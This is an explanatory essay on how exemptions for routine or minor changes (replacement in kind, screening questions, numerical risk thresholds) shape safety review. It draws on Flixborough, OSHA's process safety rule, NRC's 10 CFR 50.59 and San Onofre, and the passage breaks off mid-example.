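# How exemptions for routine or minor changes affect the safety review of frequently modified systems

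## Why safety reviews exempt routine and minor changes

In a safety review, people with the authority to stop the work examine a system, or a change to one, for possible harm before it goes into use. Chemical plants, medical-device makers and software companies all run such reviews, but most exempt repairs, everyday operation, and changes that somebody has judged too small to matter. When owners modify a system often, more of the work can skip review than go through it, so how people decide what to exempt matters a great deal.

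*Replacement in Kind* (2020), a guideline for industrial sites from the insurer's consulting arm AXA XL Risk Consulting, uses the replacement of a valve to show which changes need review. If a chemical plant replaces a worn valve with an identical one, the job is a repair that needs no review, and few people would want a meeting about it. Review is needed if the spare has the right size and pressure rating but a different stem. In the guideline's example, the old valve has a rising stem, a rod that climbs out of the valve body as the operator turns the wheel, while the stem on the spare does not rise. The operating procedure tells the operator to open the valve by a set number of turns. The change presumably needs review because the same number of turns may not open the new valve equally far, and the operator can no longer check by looking at the stem.

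Somebody has to notice that difference, usually with a work order in hand and a line out of service. They then screen the change, which means quickly deciding whether it needs the full review. If it does, the valve change goes through management of change, the procedure by which an organisation identifies, reviews, approves and records changes to a hazardous system. *Introduction to Management of Change*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the usual steps. One person requests the change, qualified people who are normally independent of the requester look for added risk, and often someone else gives the final approval. Others then inform or train the operators and update the documents.

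If the screener decides that no review is needed, the crew fits the valve. The usual reason is that the new valve is a replacement in kind. In the US process safety rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), this means a replacement that "satisfies the design specification". The screener may also have an exemption list, a written list of operations or kinds of change that may go ahead without the full review. AXA XL Risk Consulting advises each site to base this list on its most common replacements.

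Turning the replacement valve is a routine operation, a task that people repeat under an existing procedure without a review each time. OSHA's guidance to employers lets operators adjust a process within set limits of pressure, temperature and flow, and asks for a review only when they want to go outside those limits. These exemptions depend on a baseline, the reviewed version of the system against which people compare a change. The identical valve counts as "the same" because somebody once reviewed the plant with a valve of that specification in it.

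### Flixborough and the start of formal change review

Formal change review developed in the process industries, and the accident engineers usually cite in support of it happened at Flixborough, in the east of England. The Nypro works there made a raw material for nylon. One section passed hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, under pressure through a row of six reactors. On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long. Those at a meeting that day decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart.

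A Court of Inquiry later heard evidence from everyone at that meeting and concluded in *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975) that none of them had seen the connection as more than "a routine plumbing job". The job was harder than that because each reactor stood 14 inches below the one before it, so the pipe needed a dog-leg, and the openings were 28 inches wide while the largest suitable pipe on site was 20. The engineers checked that a straight 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and hold the pressure, but did not calculate whether the bent pipe and the flexible bellows at each end would withstand the strain, which included some 38 tonnes of thrust at working pressure. They consulted neither the British Standard nor the bellows maker's guide, and their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The assembly was complete by the evening of 29 March.

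The pipe then held for almost two months before it failed, which suggests that uneventful running does not prove a change harmless. According to *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an anniversary article in The Chemical Engineer, calculations showed that the bellows would very probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar above atmospheric pressure, while the relief valve would open only at 11.0. On 1 June, during a start-up, the pipe gave way and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people on the site and damaging 1,821 houses. The UK regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, still accepts in *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* that a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture. The Court had examined that theory at length and rejected it because it needed a long chain of improbable events.

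Nypro had no adequate procedure for reviewing changes, so the pipe at Flixborough was not exempted from one. The chemical engineer Richard Mundy notes in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a separate article in the same magazine, that few people appreciated the idea of management of change in 1974 and that the modification went through no formal design or testing process. The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody on site had both the training in mechanical engineering and the standing to insist on such a process. The case is still relevant to exemptions because it is a well-documented example of people in a hurry to restart who classified a job by its appearance and got it wrong, and a screener makes the same kind of classification with a form.

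The Court wanted any modification to meet the same standards of design, construction, testing and maintenance as the original plant. Its call for inspection by an officially recognised competent person before restart was narrower, covering pressure systems after "any significant modification". The inspection recommendation therefore included a threshold from the beginning, but the Court left others to define it.

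In the United States, OSHA issued its process safety rule on 24 February 1992. Explaining the part on management of change, OSHA (1992) wrote that many of the incidents it had reviewed followed a change to the process, and gave Flixborough as an example. Before making any change, employers would have to consider its technical basis, its effects on safety, health and operating procedures, how long it would last and who must authorise it.

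OSHA's original proposal exempted replacements in kind but did not define them. Johnson Wax complained, Exxon offered a definition, and OSHA adopted it almost word for word. Other firms asked OSHA to exclude trivial work. The American Iron and Steel Institute pointed out that the building around a steel process can be very large, and that many alterations to it have no effect on the process inside. OSHA agreed and limited that part of the rule to facilities that affect a covered process.

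Some companies wanted OSHA to require more review. Air Products asked it to extend the rule to changes in procedure, and OSHA did. OSHA had also proposed to waive the permit for hot work (welding, cutting and other jobs that make sparks) whenever the person responsible for authorising the work was present. A trade-union body objected, and so did Hoechst Celanese, Vulcan Chemicals and Mars, even though the waiver would have reduced the companies' paperwork. Mars argued that the permit reminds workers of the steps of the job, and that a supervisor's presence does not ensure that they follow those steps. OSHA dropped the waiver.

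### The case for letting work through

The argument for exemptions starts with the number of changes a site would otherwise have to review. AXA XL Risk Consulting holds that, given the amount of maintenance at any large site, a change system with no way to screen out what is not a true change would "soon break down completely". Its guideline gives no counts of jobs or reviewers, so the size of the overload rests on trade experience. The claim is still plausible, because a single review occupies a requester, one or more reviewers and often a separate approver before anyone corrects a drawing. AIChE notes that sites with many changes may need to put more people on the work, but this helps only up to a point, because the engineers who know a plant well enough to review it tend to be the ones who keep it running.

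Overloaded people also judge badly, and Flixborough supports exemptions on this point. The Court considered the engineer responsible for the cracked reactor's area a thoroughly reliable practical man whose excessive workload led him into error. Having to approve every gasket and filter as well would not have helped him judge the pipe better. The Department of Employment report also endorses a principle from V. C. Marshall, safety adviser to the Transport and General Workers' Union, that effort has to go to the risks above some level because nobody can eliminate hazard entirely.

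Delaying a change can also be dangerous. While the worn valve waits for its review, the plant must either keep running with it or shut down. Amoco told OSHA during the 1992 rulemaking that shutdowns and start-ups are inherently dangerous, and the Flixborough pipe failed during a start-up. Mundy adds that where the process is inefficient, safety improvements may come late and people may try to get round it. Dodging a review is worse than exempting a change officially, because an auditor can see who wrote an exemption and what its limits are, but has no record to check when someone avoids the form altogether.

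The strongest argument for these exemptions rests on the earlier review more than on workload. A true replacement in kind returns the plant to a state that reviewers have already examined, so a second review would repeat the first. The same holds for routine operation within reviewed limits. If the replacement really matches the baseline, the first review covers it too, and exempting it does not reduce safety.

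A minor change can also get a reduced review, in which someone still assesses it, instead of a full review or none. OSHA suggests that a checklist may be enough when the effect of a change is minor and well understood, provided an authorised person reviews the checklist and the people affected are told about the change. In British good practice, as described in HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, every modification goes through formal procedures, and a competent person decides whether it needs a hazard study and how detailed the study should be.

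### Judging a change before analysing it

A screener has to decide whether a change is "minor and well understood" before anyone has done the analysis needed to establish that. The screener therefore exempts the change based on how it looks, and people learn its consequences later, through study or an accident.

AXA XL Risk Consulting describes a paradox in the label "replacement in kind". The label exists so that work can go ahead without review, yet someone must review the work to know whether the label applies. The guideline's solution is a list of examples that reviewers have already cleared, which staff can compare with a new job. This works when the match is exact, but the guideline also warns that manufacturers frequently change gasket materials and production methods, and that they also change a part's pressure rating or installation instructions. Staff may also have adjusted the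 process over the years to suit the wear in the old part, in which case a perfect new part no longer suits the process. Someone comparing the old and new valves side by side might not see any of these problems.

HSE cautions that a change may affect areas of the plant far from where it is made. It therefore advises considering the whole plant when looking for hazards, but a screener who did that for each job would be carrying out the full review.

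Flixborough also involved a more routine change than the pipe. Before the fifth reactor cracked, staff had dealt with a small leak by spraying cooling water on the outside of the shell. The water contained nitrate from a treatment additive, and the nitrate caused the corrosion that cracked the steel. Spraying a leak with plant water looks routine. Mundy is not certain that even a formal change review would have caught the danger, since the team might have needed both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes. A quick check would have been far less likely to catch it.

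Frequent modification makes all of this worse. A screener who seldom errs will still make a fair number of mistakes over hundreds of decisions, and the small effects of many changes can add up. People also grant an exemption by comparing a task with the reviewed version of the system, and later changes move the real system away from that version. A task that was safe when it went on the exemption list can therefore become unsafe even if the task itself stays the same.

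Something similar happened at Flixborough, where at least one technician used to let the pressure climb slightly above its working value during start-ups, to about 9.2 kg/cm², and then vent the excess by hand. The Court insisted that this was not dangerous in the plant as originally designed, because the safety valves would have released any serious excess at 11 kg/cm². Once the by-pass was installed, however, its pipe could fail before the safety valves opened. No one can establish that the practice caused the explosion, because the explosion destroyed the control-room records and killed the witnesses most likely to know what the pressure did that afternoon. But a reviewer who had correctly cleared the practice in 1973 could not have relied on that clearance by April 1974, because the by-pass had made the practice unsafe.

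Periodic updates limit the damage, since OSHA requires employers to revise a plant's hazard analysis at least every five years to match the current process. Employers must also correct the safety information whenever a reviewed change affects it, but a change wrongly treated as a replacement in kind skips review and so prompts no correction. If this happened once a week, about 260 uncorrected changes could accumulate between updates, and each new screening decision would compare the job with documents that matched the plant slightly less well.

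## How screening rules decide which changes are exempt

A screener who compares a job with the plant's documents also needs a way to tell which differences matter. Screening rules have done this in three ways. Some list categories of exempt changes, such as replacements in kind. Others give the screener questions about what the change could do, and exempt it if every answer is no. A third kind exempts any change that stays below a numerical limit, such as a maximum increase in the yearly chance of an accident.

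To apply a category, a screener has to know the part being changed. To answer questions about a change's effects, they also have to know the plant around the part, and to apply a number they often need a mathematical model of the plant. The US process safety rule uses a category, while the US nuclear rule uses questions. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting companies answer some of those questions with numbers. Regulators of medical devices and developers of AI models also have to choose between categories, questions and numbers.

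### Exempt categories in the process safety rule

Paragraph (l) of OSHA's process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. The rule exempts replacements in kind, which it defines only as replacements that satisfy the design specification. An employer can install such a part without following these procedures, which include training operators and maintenance workers before start-up.

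A screener decides whether a replacement part is exempt by comparing it with the specification. Suppose a mechanic has a spare bearing and a spare impeller, the spinning wheel that pushes liquid through a pump. The bearing has the specified dimensions, load rating and clearance, so it is a replacement in kind and exempt, even if it comes from another maker. The impeller is a centimetre wider than the specification allows. It fits the casing and would look right to most people, but it would raise the pressure in the pipes downstream and put more load on the motor, so fitting it is a change that needs review.

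The seal ring is a doubtful case. The specification calls for a fluoroelastomer, a type of synthetic rubber that resists hot oils and many solvents. The spare is a fluoroelastomer of a different grade from the old ring, and some grades swell badly in methanol while others tolerate it. A screener who reads the definition literally would exempt the spare because it meets the specification, even though it might swell and leak. A more careful screener would ask why the specification calls for that rubber, and would probably send the ring for review.

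It is unclear whether the spare ring counts as a change only because the specification is vague. If the specification had included the grade, the spare would clearly be a change. Vaguer specifications therefore widen the exemption, so a plant with poor documents can exempt more than a plant with good ones. This is undesirable because the plant with poor documents presumably knows less about its hazards.

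For some reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts part of the design description in a class called Tier 1, which the owner can change only with special approval. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC found that some applicants had put more into Tier 1 than they needed to, which created work over changes with "minimal safety significance". The NRC cites change requests made during the construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4, some of which may not have mattered to safety. The people who wrote the original description had determined, perhaps without realising it, how many later changes would need special approval.

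OSHA lets the employer choose who compares the part with the specification, whether an engineer, a maintenance planner or the mechanic. If that person decides that the part is a change, the review is kept on file. If they decide that it is a replacement in kind, paragraph (l) requires no record of the decision, and the only trace may be a work order and an invoice. Employers must audit their own compliance at least every three years, and OSHA can send inspectors, but the file of reviewed changes contains only those that somebody recognised as changes. To catch the wrong seal ring, an auditor would have to go through the maintenance orders and compare each part with its specification.

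Screening changes by category is quick and requires little training. Two screeners with the same clear specification will usually agree on whether a change is exempt, and neither has to predict how the change will affect the rest of the plant.

Paragraph (j) of the same rule requires employers to make sure that spare parts suit the process they will be used in, with no exception for replacements in kind. An employer could therefore be right that a replacement ring needed no review and still violate the rule by fitting the wrong one. Whether a change needs review is a separate question from whether it is sound, and the NRC and its critics later argued over both at much greater length.

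### Questions about effects in the nuclear rule

The NRC's rule on changes, 10 CFR 50.59, applies to licensees, the companies licensed to run reactors. They assess changes against the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses behind the claim that it can withstand accidents. The NRC granted the licence based on that report, and the licensee must keep it up to date.

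A licensee may change the plant without asking the NRC first, unless the change alters the technical specifications attached to the licence or meets any of eight criteria. In those cases the licensee must apply for a licence amendment. The NRC then gives public notice, members of the public can request a hearing, and NRC staff write up their reasons for approving or refusing the application. Dapas, Dean and Tracy, then senior NRC officials, write in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (2015) that licensees make many changes over a plant's life, so the criteria are meant to focus the staff's attention on the significant ones.

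Before any of this, the licensee's engineers are supposed to have established through ordinary design work that the change is safe and effective. Somebody then screens it, which under 50.59 means deciding whether it counts as a change to the plant described in the safety report. It counts if it affects a function that the design relies on, the way people perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. New paint on an office door would drop out here. Whatever remains goes to a written evaluation, and the licensee must apply for an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

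1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report already evaluates;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already evaluated;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction already evaluated;
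5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any already evaluated;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any already evaluated;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the safety report describes and that the licensee used in setting the design bases or in the safety analyses.

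Suppose a licensee wants to replace an emergency cooling pump with a newer model that has a digital controller and takes a few seconds longer to reach full flow. The change would not affect how often pipes break, because an emergency pump does not cause pipe breaks. The likelihood of a malfunction depends on the new model's record. The slower start could leave the fuel hotter for longer after a pipe break, which could affect the consequences of the accident and whether the tubes around the fuel stay below their temperature limit.

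The controller is easier to overlook. If the plant has two such pumps running the same software, one fault could stop both, but the safety report may have considered only the loss of one. Losing both would then be a malfunction with a different result from those in the report, and the licensee would probably need a license amendment. A screener working from a category of exempt changes would have compared the new pump with its specification and might never have considered the other pump.

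The first four criteria depend on the phrase "more than a minimal increase". Until the NRC revised the rule in 1999, a licensee needed approval for any change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all, which, read strictly, included many harmless changes. The revised rule allows small increases without approval but does not say how small they must be. Licensees decide that themselves, using guidance written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, and endorsed by the NRC in November 2000. They have an incentive to find that an increase is minimal, because otherwise they have to wait for NRC approval and may face a public hearing.

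The eighth criterion covers calculation methods rather than equipment. Without it, a licensee could increase the calculated margin of safety by switching to a more lenient method while leaving the plant unchanged. Under the rule, a licensee departs from a method if it changes part of the method, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. Switching to a different method is also a departure, unless the NRC has approved that method for the intended application.

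Under 50.59, a licensee that decides a change needs no amendment must keep a written evaluation giving its reasons. The industry guidance asks for more detail when the change is more complex or matters more to safety. NRC inspectors read only a sample of these evaluations, so an inspector could find and dispute a wrong decision, but might never read the evaluation that contains it.

Dapas and colleagues point out that the threshold for NRC approval does not depend on a change's size or complexity. For example, a licensee may need approval to run one calculation in a new way but may not need it to replace some of the plant's largest components.

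### The San Onofre steam generators

Southern California Edison replaced some of its largest components this way at San Onofre, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In the plant's steam generators, hot radioactive water from the reactor ran through thousands of thin metal tubes and boiled the clean water around them to make steam for a turbine. The tube walls kept the radioactive water out of the clean water. Edison installed new steam generators, made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 in January 2011.

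Edison had evaluated the replacement under 50.59 and concluded that it needed an amendment only for the related technical specifications, which covered tube inspection and repair and the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. NRC inspectors reviewed the Unit 2 evaluation in preparation for the replacement and found nothing wrong with it.

On 31 January 2012 one of Unit 3's new steam generators began to leak, and Edison shut the reactor down. The radiation did no measurable harm; Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at about 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the yearly limit. Inspections then found a more worrying problem. In Unit 3, more than 100 tubes were significantly worn from rubbing against their neighbours. Unit 2, already shut down for planned tests, had unexpected wear at the bars that restrain the tubes, and two of its tubes had also rubbed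 together. Both units were still in their first operating cycle with the new steam generators.

Steam and water flowing past the tubes had made the tubes' U-shaped bends vibrate until they struck each other. Because of a design error, conditions inside the generators were more severe than the designers expected. NRC investigators identified the modelling of heat and flow as the probable cause. In October 2012 Edison asked to run Unit 2 at no more than 70 per cent power for up to 150 days before inspecting its tubes again. On 7 June 2013 the company announced it would close both units permanently.

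Public interest groups and members of Congress wanted to know how Edison could have replaced the steam generators without first obtaining an amendment. The NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, examined the question in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). The office also sought to learn from NRC officials whether an amendment review could have found the problem.

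The inquiry criticised the NRC on three counts, which Dapas and colleagues list in their reply. Inspectors from its Region IV office had missed opportunities in 2009 to spot weaknesses in Edison's screening and evaluation. The team that investigated the leak in 2012 had not documented whether Edison needed an amendment. And the NRC had been inconsistent in overseeing Edison's two-yearly updates to the safety analysis report.

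The most concrete weakness was in the screening. At least 14 methods of evaluation in the safety report's section on mechanical systems changed with the steam generators, but Edison mentioned none of them in its screening. The evaluation therefore did not address whether any of these changes was a departure that required NRC approval under the eighth criterion.

Edison reviewed its switch from the computer program ANSYS to ABAQUS, but treated it as a change to part of a method. NRC inspectors considered it a move to a different method, which meant Edison should have established whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for that use. NRC staff had differing views on this, although the agency's specialists in the rule agreed that Edison had violated it. The inspectors classed the violation as minor because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would ever need approval. Another change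 replaced a computer program with hand calculations, and the staff decided to remind licensees that even a simple manual calculation can count as a method.

During the same review, the staff found a misleading sentence in the industry guidance. A licensee could take it to mean that a revised method need only match the previous revision, but the rule requires a comparison with the version in the safety report. Each revision could then give essentially the same results as the one before, while small differences added up and moved the method steadily away from the version in the report. Edison's evaluation had quoted the guidance on this point. The staff did not think the quotation caused the evaluation's shortcomings, but they began revising the NRC's endorsement of the guidance to exclude the sentence.

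### Whether a change needs approval and whether it is sound

Dapas and colleagues agreed that licensees needed clearer guidance and inspectors needed more training, but they did not accept that these shortcomings explained the worn tubes. In their view, the rule, the industry guidance and the results of Edison's evaluation "did not have any bearing" on the design error, and the rule needed no revision.

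They argue that 50.59 determines only whether a licensee must ask the NRC before making a change. A separate set of requirements, called design control, covers whether the design works and requires people other than the original designers to check it. That check should come before the 50.59 evaluation, and it applies whether or not the change needs an amendment. The NRC found that Edison had violated these requirements by failing to verify the design. It rated the violation's safety significance as low to moderate at Unit 3 and very low at Unit 2, where no tube had leaked.

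Whether a change needs approval is a separate question from whether the design is sound. A sound design may need approval if, for example, an engineer proves its strength with an excellent program that the NRC has never examined. On the staff's account, the San Onofre generators were an unsound design that did not need approval. By 2013 nobody doubted that the generators' tubes had worn badly, but people still disputed the procedure for deciding whether the plant was ready to restart. That May, an NRC licensing board ruled that the procedure amounted to a licence amendment, and the Commission later vacated the ruling as moot.

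The staff are also right that even a perfect evaluation would not have fixed the steam generators. Edison did not know about the design error, so it would have assumed the design was adequate when answering every question about the tubes. If the model understated the forces on the tubes, even an honest engineer would have wrongly answered that the tubes had not become more likely to fail. A set of questions can draw a screener's attention to effects that a category would miss, but the answers are reliable only if the engineering behind them is sound.

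The staff's reply is less convincing on whether an amendment would have helped. If Edison had needed one for the new design, NRC reviewers would have examined the design before approving it, and members of the public could have requested a hearing. The reviewers might still have missed the error, since specialists at Edison and Mitsubishi had missed it and the reviewers might have relied on the same modelling. But Dapas and colleagues also describe plans to update the NRC's inspection procedures to flag major modifications that technical experts may need to examine before operation, which suggests they thought earlier expert scrutiny could help.

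The 14 missing methods matter because, if even one of the changes had been a departure under the eighth criterion, Edison would have needed an amendment, and NRC reviewers would have seen at least some of the design before the generators ran. The staff maintain that their follow-up inspections supported Edison's conclusion that it did not need one. However, they are not disinterested, since one of the three officials who sent the reply headed Region IV, the office whose 2009 inspection the Inspector General had criticised.

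The staff defended that inspection on the grounds that inspectors sample a licensee's work and do not aim to examine all of it. More hours on 50.59 would require a larger budget or fewer hours on something else, and a recent review of the inspection programme had found no need for them. This is reasonable budgeting, but sampling also means that the NRC relies on licensees to apply the criteria properly in the evaluations its inspectors do not select.

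### Numerical thresholds and the NRC's 2026 proposal

Defining a word like "minimal" with a number can reduce the judgement needed to apply it. The simplest thresholds use something measurable, such as the pressure limits for routine operation, which anyone can check on a gauge. These limits can still go out of date, as the safety-valve setting at Flixborough did once the by-pass was installed.

Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that sets out the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and calculates how often to expect each one. Its main results include the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of times per year that the reactor's fuel would suffer serious damage, and the large early release frequency, which covers major releases of radioactive material that happen too soon for emergency measures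 to protect people nearby.

Suppose, using invented figures for the same emergency cooling pump, that a pipe break requires the pump once in 1,000 years, that the old pump fails to start 2 times in 1,000, and that the backup then fails 1 time in 10. Multiplied together, these give a yearly chance of core damage by this route of 2 in 10 million. If the new pump fails twice as often, the chance rises by 2 in 10 million, to 4 in 10 million. Under a threshold that exempted any increase of up to 1 in a million, the licensee could fit the new pump without asking anyone. An engineer judging by the wording alone might well have called a doubling of the pump's failure rate more than minimal.

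The calculation assumes that the backup keeps its 1 in 10 chance of failure. If both pumps run the same software and whatever stops one also stops the other, the backup offers no protection. The chance of damage then rises to 4 in a million, well over the threshold. An analyst who missed the shared software would still report 4 in 10 million and exempt the pump. A threshold makes the comparison precise, but the comparison covers only the hazards that the analyst included in the model.

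In July 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which it called its most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. The proposal follows a May 2025 executive order for the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that officials estimate the rule could save the NRC and the industry as much as $1.86 billion. Two of the rule's many provisions would change 50.59.

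One option would let licensees use the results of a risk assessment to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. TRTR's *Risk-Informing 10 CFR 50.59 and Allowing Flexibility for Changes to Methods*, a notice of a public meeting the NRC held on 5 August, links this option to the first two criteria, which cover the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. Power Magazine's looser description also includes the consequences of accidents. The magazine names core damage frequency and large early release frequency as possible measures but gives no cut-off for either. Licensees would also consider safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The NRC intends the risk results to supplement the existing analyses, not replace them, so licensees could choose whether to use them to answer some of the questions.

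The three designs can then be set side by side, with the NRC's proposal standing for the numerical threshold:

| Design | Who decides | On what information | What record remains | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt categories (29 CFR 1910.119(l)) | Whoever the employer chooses | The part and its design specification | For an exempt part, none under paragraph (l), though there may be a work order | The employer's own auditors, at least every three years, and OSHA inspectors |
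| Questions about effects (10 CFR 50.59) | The licensee | The safety analysis report and the engineering work on the change | A written evaluation with reasons | NRC inspectors, by sampling |
| Numerical threshold (proposed option in 50.59) | The licensee | A risk model of the plant, with safety margins and defence in depth | The written evaluation, now resting partly on the model's results | NRC inspectors, who would also have to understand the model |

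The other provision would loosen the eighth criterion, which Edison's screening neglected. A licensee could change its methods of calculation without prior approval if it had an acceptable programme for checking its models. The programme would have to test whether the software solves its equations correctly (verification), compare its results with measurements (validation), and estimate how uncertain those results are. The NRC would review this programme instead of each model. According to Power Magazine, the NRC argues that licensees can currently need an amendment simply because a better tool differs from the one in the safety report.

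San Onofre offers some support for this idea. The generators failed because people trusted a model that did not match what happened inside the equipment, and a duty to test models against measurements is meant to prevent that kind of mistake. The eighth criterion only requires a licensee to ask whether the NRC has to approve a method. But the licensee would run the new programme itself, and Edison failed to verify its design even though it already had a duty to do so. If another licensee checked its models badly, an NRC reviewer would have fewer chances to notice.

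The NRC would need experienced staff to judge whether a licensee's programme was good enough, and it has been losing them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high attrition at the agency and a White House budget proposal for 2027 that would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those leaving were the most senior and experienced.

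The changes to 50.59 were still a proposal in late November 2026. The comment period closed on 31 August. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that he aimed to have the commissioners review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, and a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 29 December 2026 as the publication date.

The NRC has already finished another part of the overhaul, a final rule on contested hearings that it published on 3 November and that National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes. Under the rule, the NRC expects to complete most contested proceedings over licence amendments within about 11 to 13.5 months, and some simpler ones in under six months. A licensee that concludes its change needs no amendment avoids the risk of that delay.

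In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the NRC announced a guide, available from 11 June, for certain newly designed plants whose licences rely more heavily on a risk assessment than those of existing reactors. The NRC explains that the eight criteria may not readily apply to such plants, and it accepts an industry method of evaluating changes as an alternative. To use this method, a licensee must first ask the NRC for an exemption from the relevant parts of 50.59.

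## How exempted changes escape notice and how their risks add up

Some hazardous changes will get past a screening rule, whether it relies on categories, questions or numbers. This can happen in at least five ways. A crew may mislabel a change as a like-for-like replacement, or nobody may recognise that a change has happened. Small changes can add up to a hazardous one. Two changes that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. The baseline can also shift if people compare each change with the previous version instead of the version that reviewers examined.

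### Replacements that are not like for like

ABS Group's *Change Identification Issue*, an entry in the risk consultancy's catalogue of accident causes, describes a release of sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. A maintenance department had fitted a stiffer gasket to a pipe. The new gasket would last longer in contact with the gas but would not seal properly with the bolts tightened to the old setting. The site's procedure defined a replacement in kind as one using "similar or better" materials. The department considered the new material better, so nobody reviewed the change.

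The new gasket resisted the gas better but sealed that joint less well, so an upgrade can be hazardous even when everyone agrees that the new part is superior. Clarke (2019), in *Common Failures in Management of Change*, draws on nearly 25 years of visiting industrial sites as an insurance engineer. He includes pipework upgrades to resist corrosion among the changes that need review, and he has seen sites swap one valve for another without a review. In an extreme case, a site switched to a different type of pump without a review.

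Stock shortages cause similar mistakes. Feltoe (2013), in *Recognising Small Plant Changes*, describes a technician who goes to the store for a solenoid, the electrical part that operates a valve. The right size is out of stock, but the next size up fits. The valve is on the outlet of a pressure vessel and is part of the system that empties the vessel in an emergency. With the larger solenoid, the outlet closes faster than the inlet, which can cause the overpressure the system is meant to prevent. Neither the technician nor the storekeeper knows enough about the system to see the danger.

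Feltoe therefore wants "like for like" to mean the same make, model and version. This is stricter than OSHA's definition and leaves the screener less to judge, but it would send many harmless parts to review. It would also miss changes that suppliers don't disclose. French accident investigators, writing in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), report accidents in which suppliers had changed hoses, sensors and rupture discs (thin plates that burst to relieve pressure) without saying so.

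### Changes that nobody recognises

People don't screen a change they don't recognise, however the screening rule is worded. In one case from Feltoe's collection, a plant built largely of stainless steel bought its gaskets from a new supplier. The supplier printed its logo on the face of each gasket in ink that contained chloride, which can crack stainless steel under stress. The owners had to replace almost every flange on the plant. Feltoe thinks the hazard would have been hard to spot in advance, even in a full study.

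Purchasing staff can also change a process without touching the equipment. A French chemical site changed its supplier of aluminium hydroxide, a powder it mixed with phosphoric acid. Staff tested the new powder mainly for grain size and did not measure how much heat it gave off. Technicians noticed during production that it reacted more strongly than the old powder, but their observations went unreported. In 2013 the reaction ran out of control and threw two tonnes of hot chemicals out of the reactor. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, the plant had recently changed hands and the operator could not find the risk analysis for the process.

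Sometimes only the state of the plant changes. In November 1998 a storm cut the power at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, while operators were filling a coke drum, a tall vessel for heavy oil. The drum was about 7 per cent full. Steam production resumed ten hours after the power returned, according to *Management of Change* by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). By then the oil in the feed pipe had begun to solidify, and operators could not inject steam into the drum by the normal route.

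Staff opened the drum about 37 hours after the power failed, expecting a tarry mass to drain out. Instead, hot vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people. Two years before the fire, an investigation team had recommended written procedures for cooling and emptying partly filled drums. Hansen and Gammel (2008) argue in *Management of Change* that a team with experience of operations, safety procedures and engineering calculations could have prevented the deaths by treating the situation as a change. The CSB concluded that companies should apply change review to departures from normal operation as well as to planned modifications.

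Operators need to know the limits of normal operation to recognise a departure from them. Hansen and Gammel therefore want operating procedures to set limits for all common tasks. A crew can check a temperature against a limit, but if the only criterion is "abnormal", tired people have to decide whether an unusual night counts as a change.

### Small steps that accumulate

Engineers use the term "creeping change" for a large shift made of small, unreviewed steps. The Chemical Engineer's *A new hazard identification methodology can identify creeping changes* uses the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 as its main case. The aircraft caught fire soon after refuelling in flight and exploded about six minutes later. Fuel leaks on Nimrods had become more common over the years, but people considered each leak a low risk and did not notice the increase.

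ABS Group's *Change Control Issue* describes a plant that installed an oil cooler after an assessment that did not consider the effect on the whole cooling system. Earlier projects had added many other coolers in the same way, and the system was overloaded on the first hot day. The last cooler was reviewed, so even a full review can miss accumulated effects if the reviewers look only at the individual change.

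Changes at a plant can cause damage far away from it. On 21 December 1999, a small Cessna lost engine power just after take-off from Moorabbin airport in Australia, and the pilot landed on the grass at the end of the runway. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the fault to a series of changes in how a refinery made the fuel, which together had let a contaminant through. Up to 5,000 piston-engine aircraft were grounded (Kerin, 2022, *It All Adds up*).

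Somebody has to keep a running total of whatever the changes use up, such as cooling capacity, to notice when their effects add up. A screener who sees only one work order at a time cannot keep that total, however carefully they read each order.

### Harmless changes that interact

Changes can also interact even when their effects don't add to the same total. In the 1990s a French oil depot modified a tank whose floating roof rested on the petrol and rose and fell with it. The depot added two valves in the centre of the roof, with struts longer than the roof's support legs. It also fitted automatic closing devices to the drain that carried rainwater off the roof, without checking how much water the drain could still discharge.

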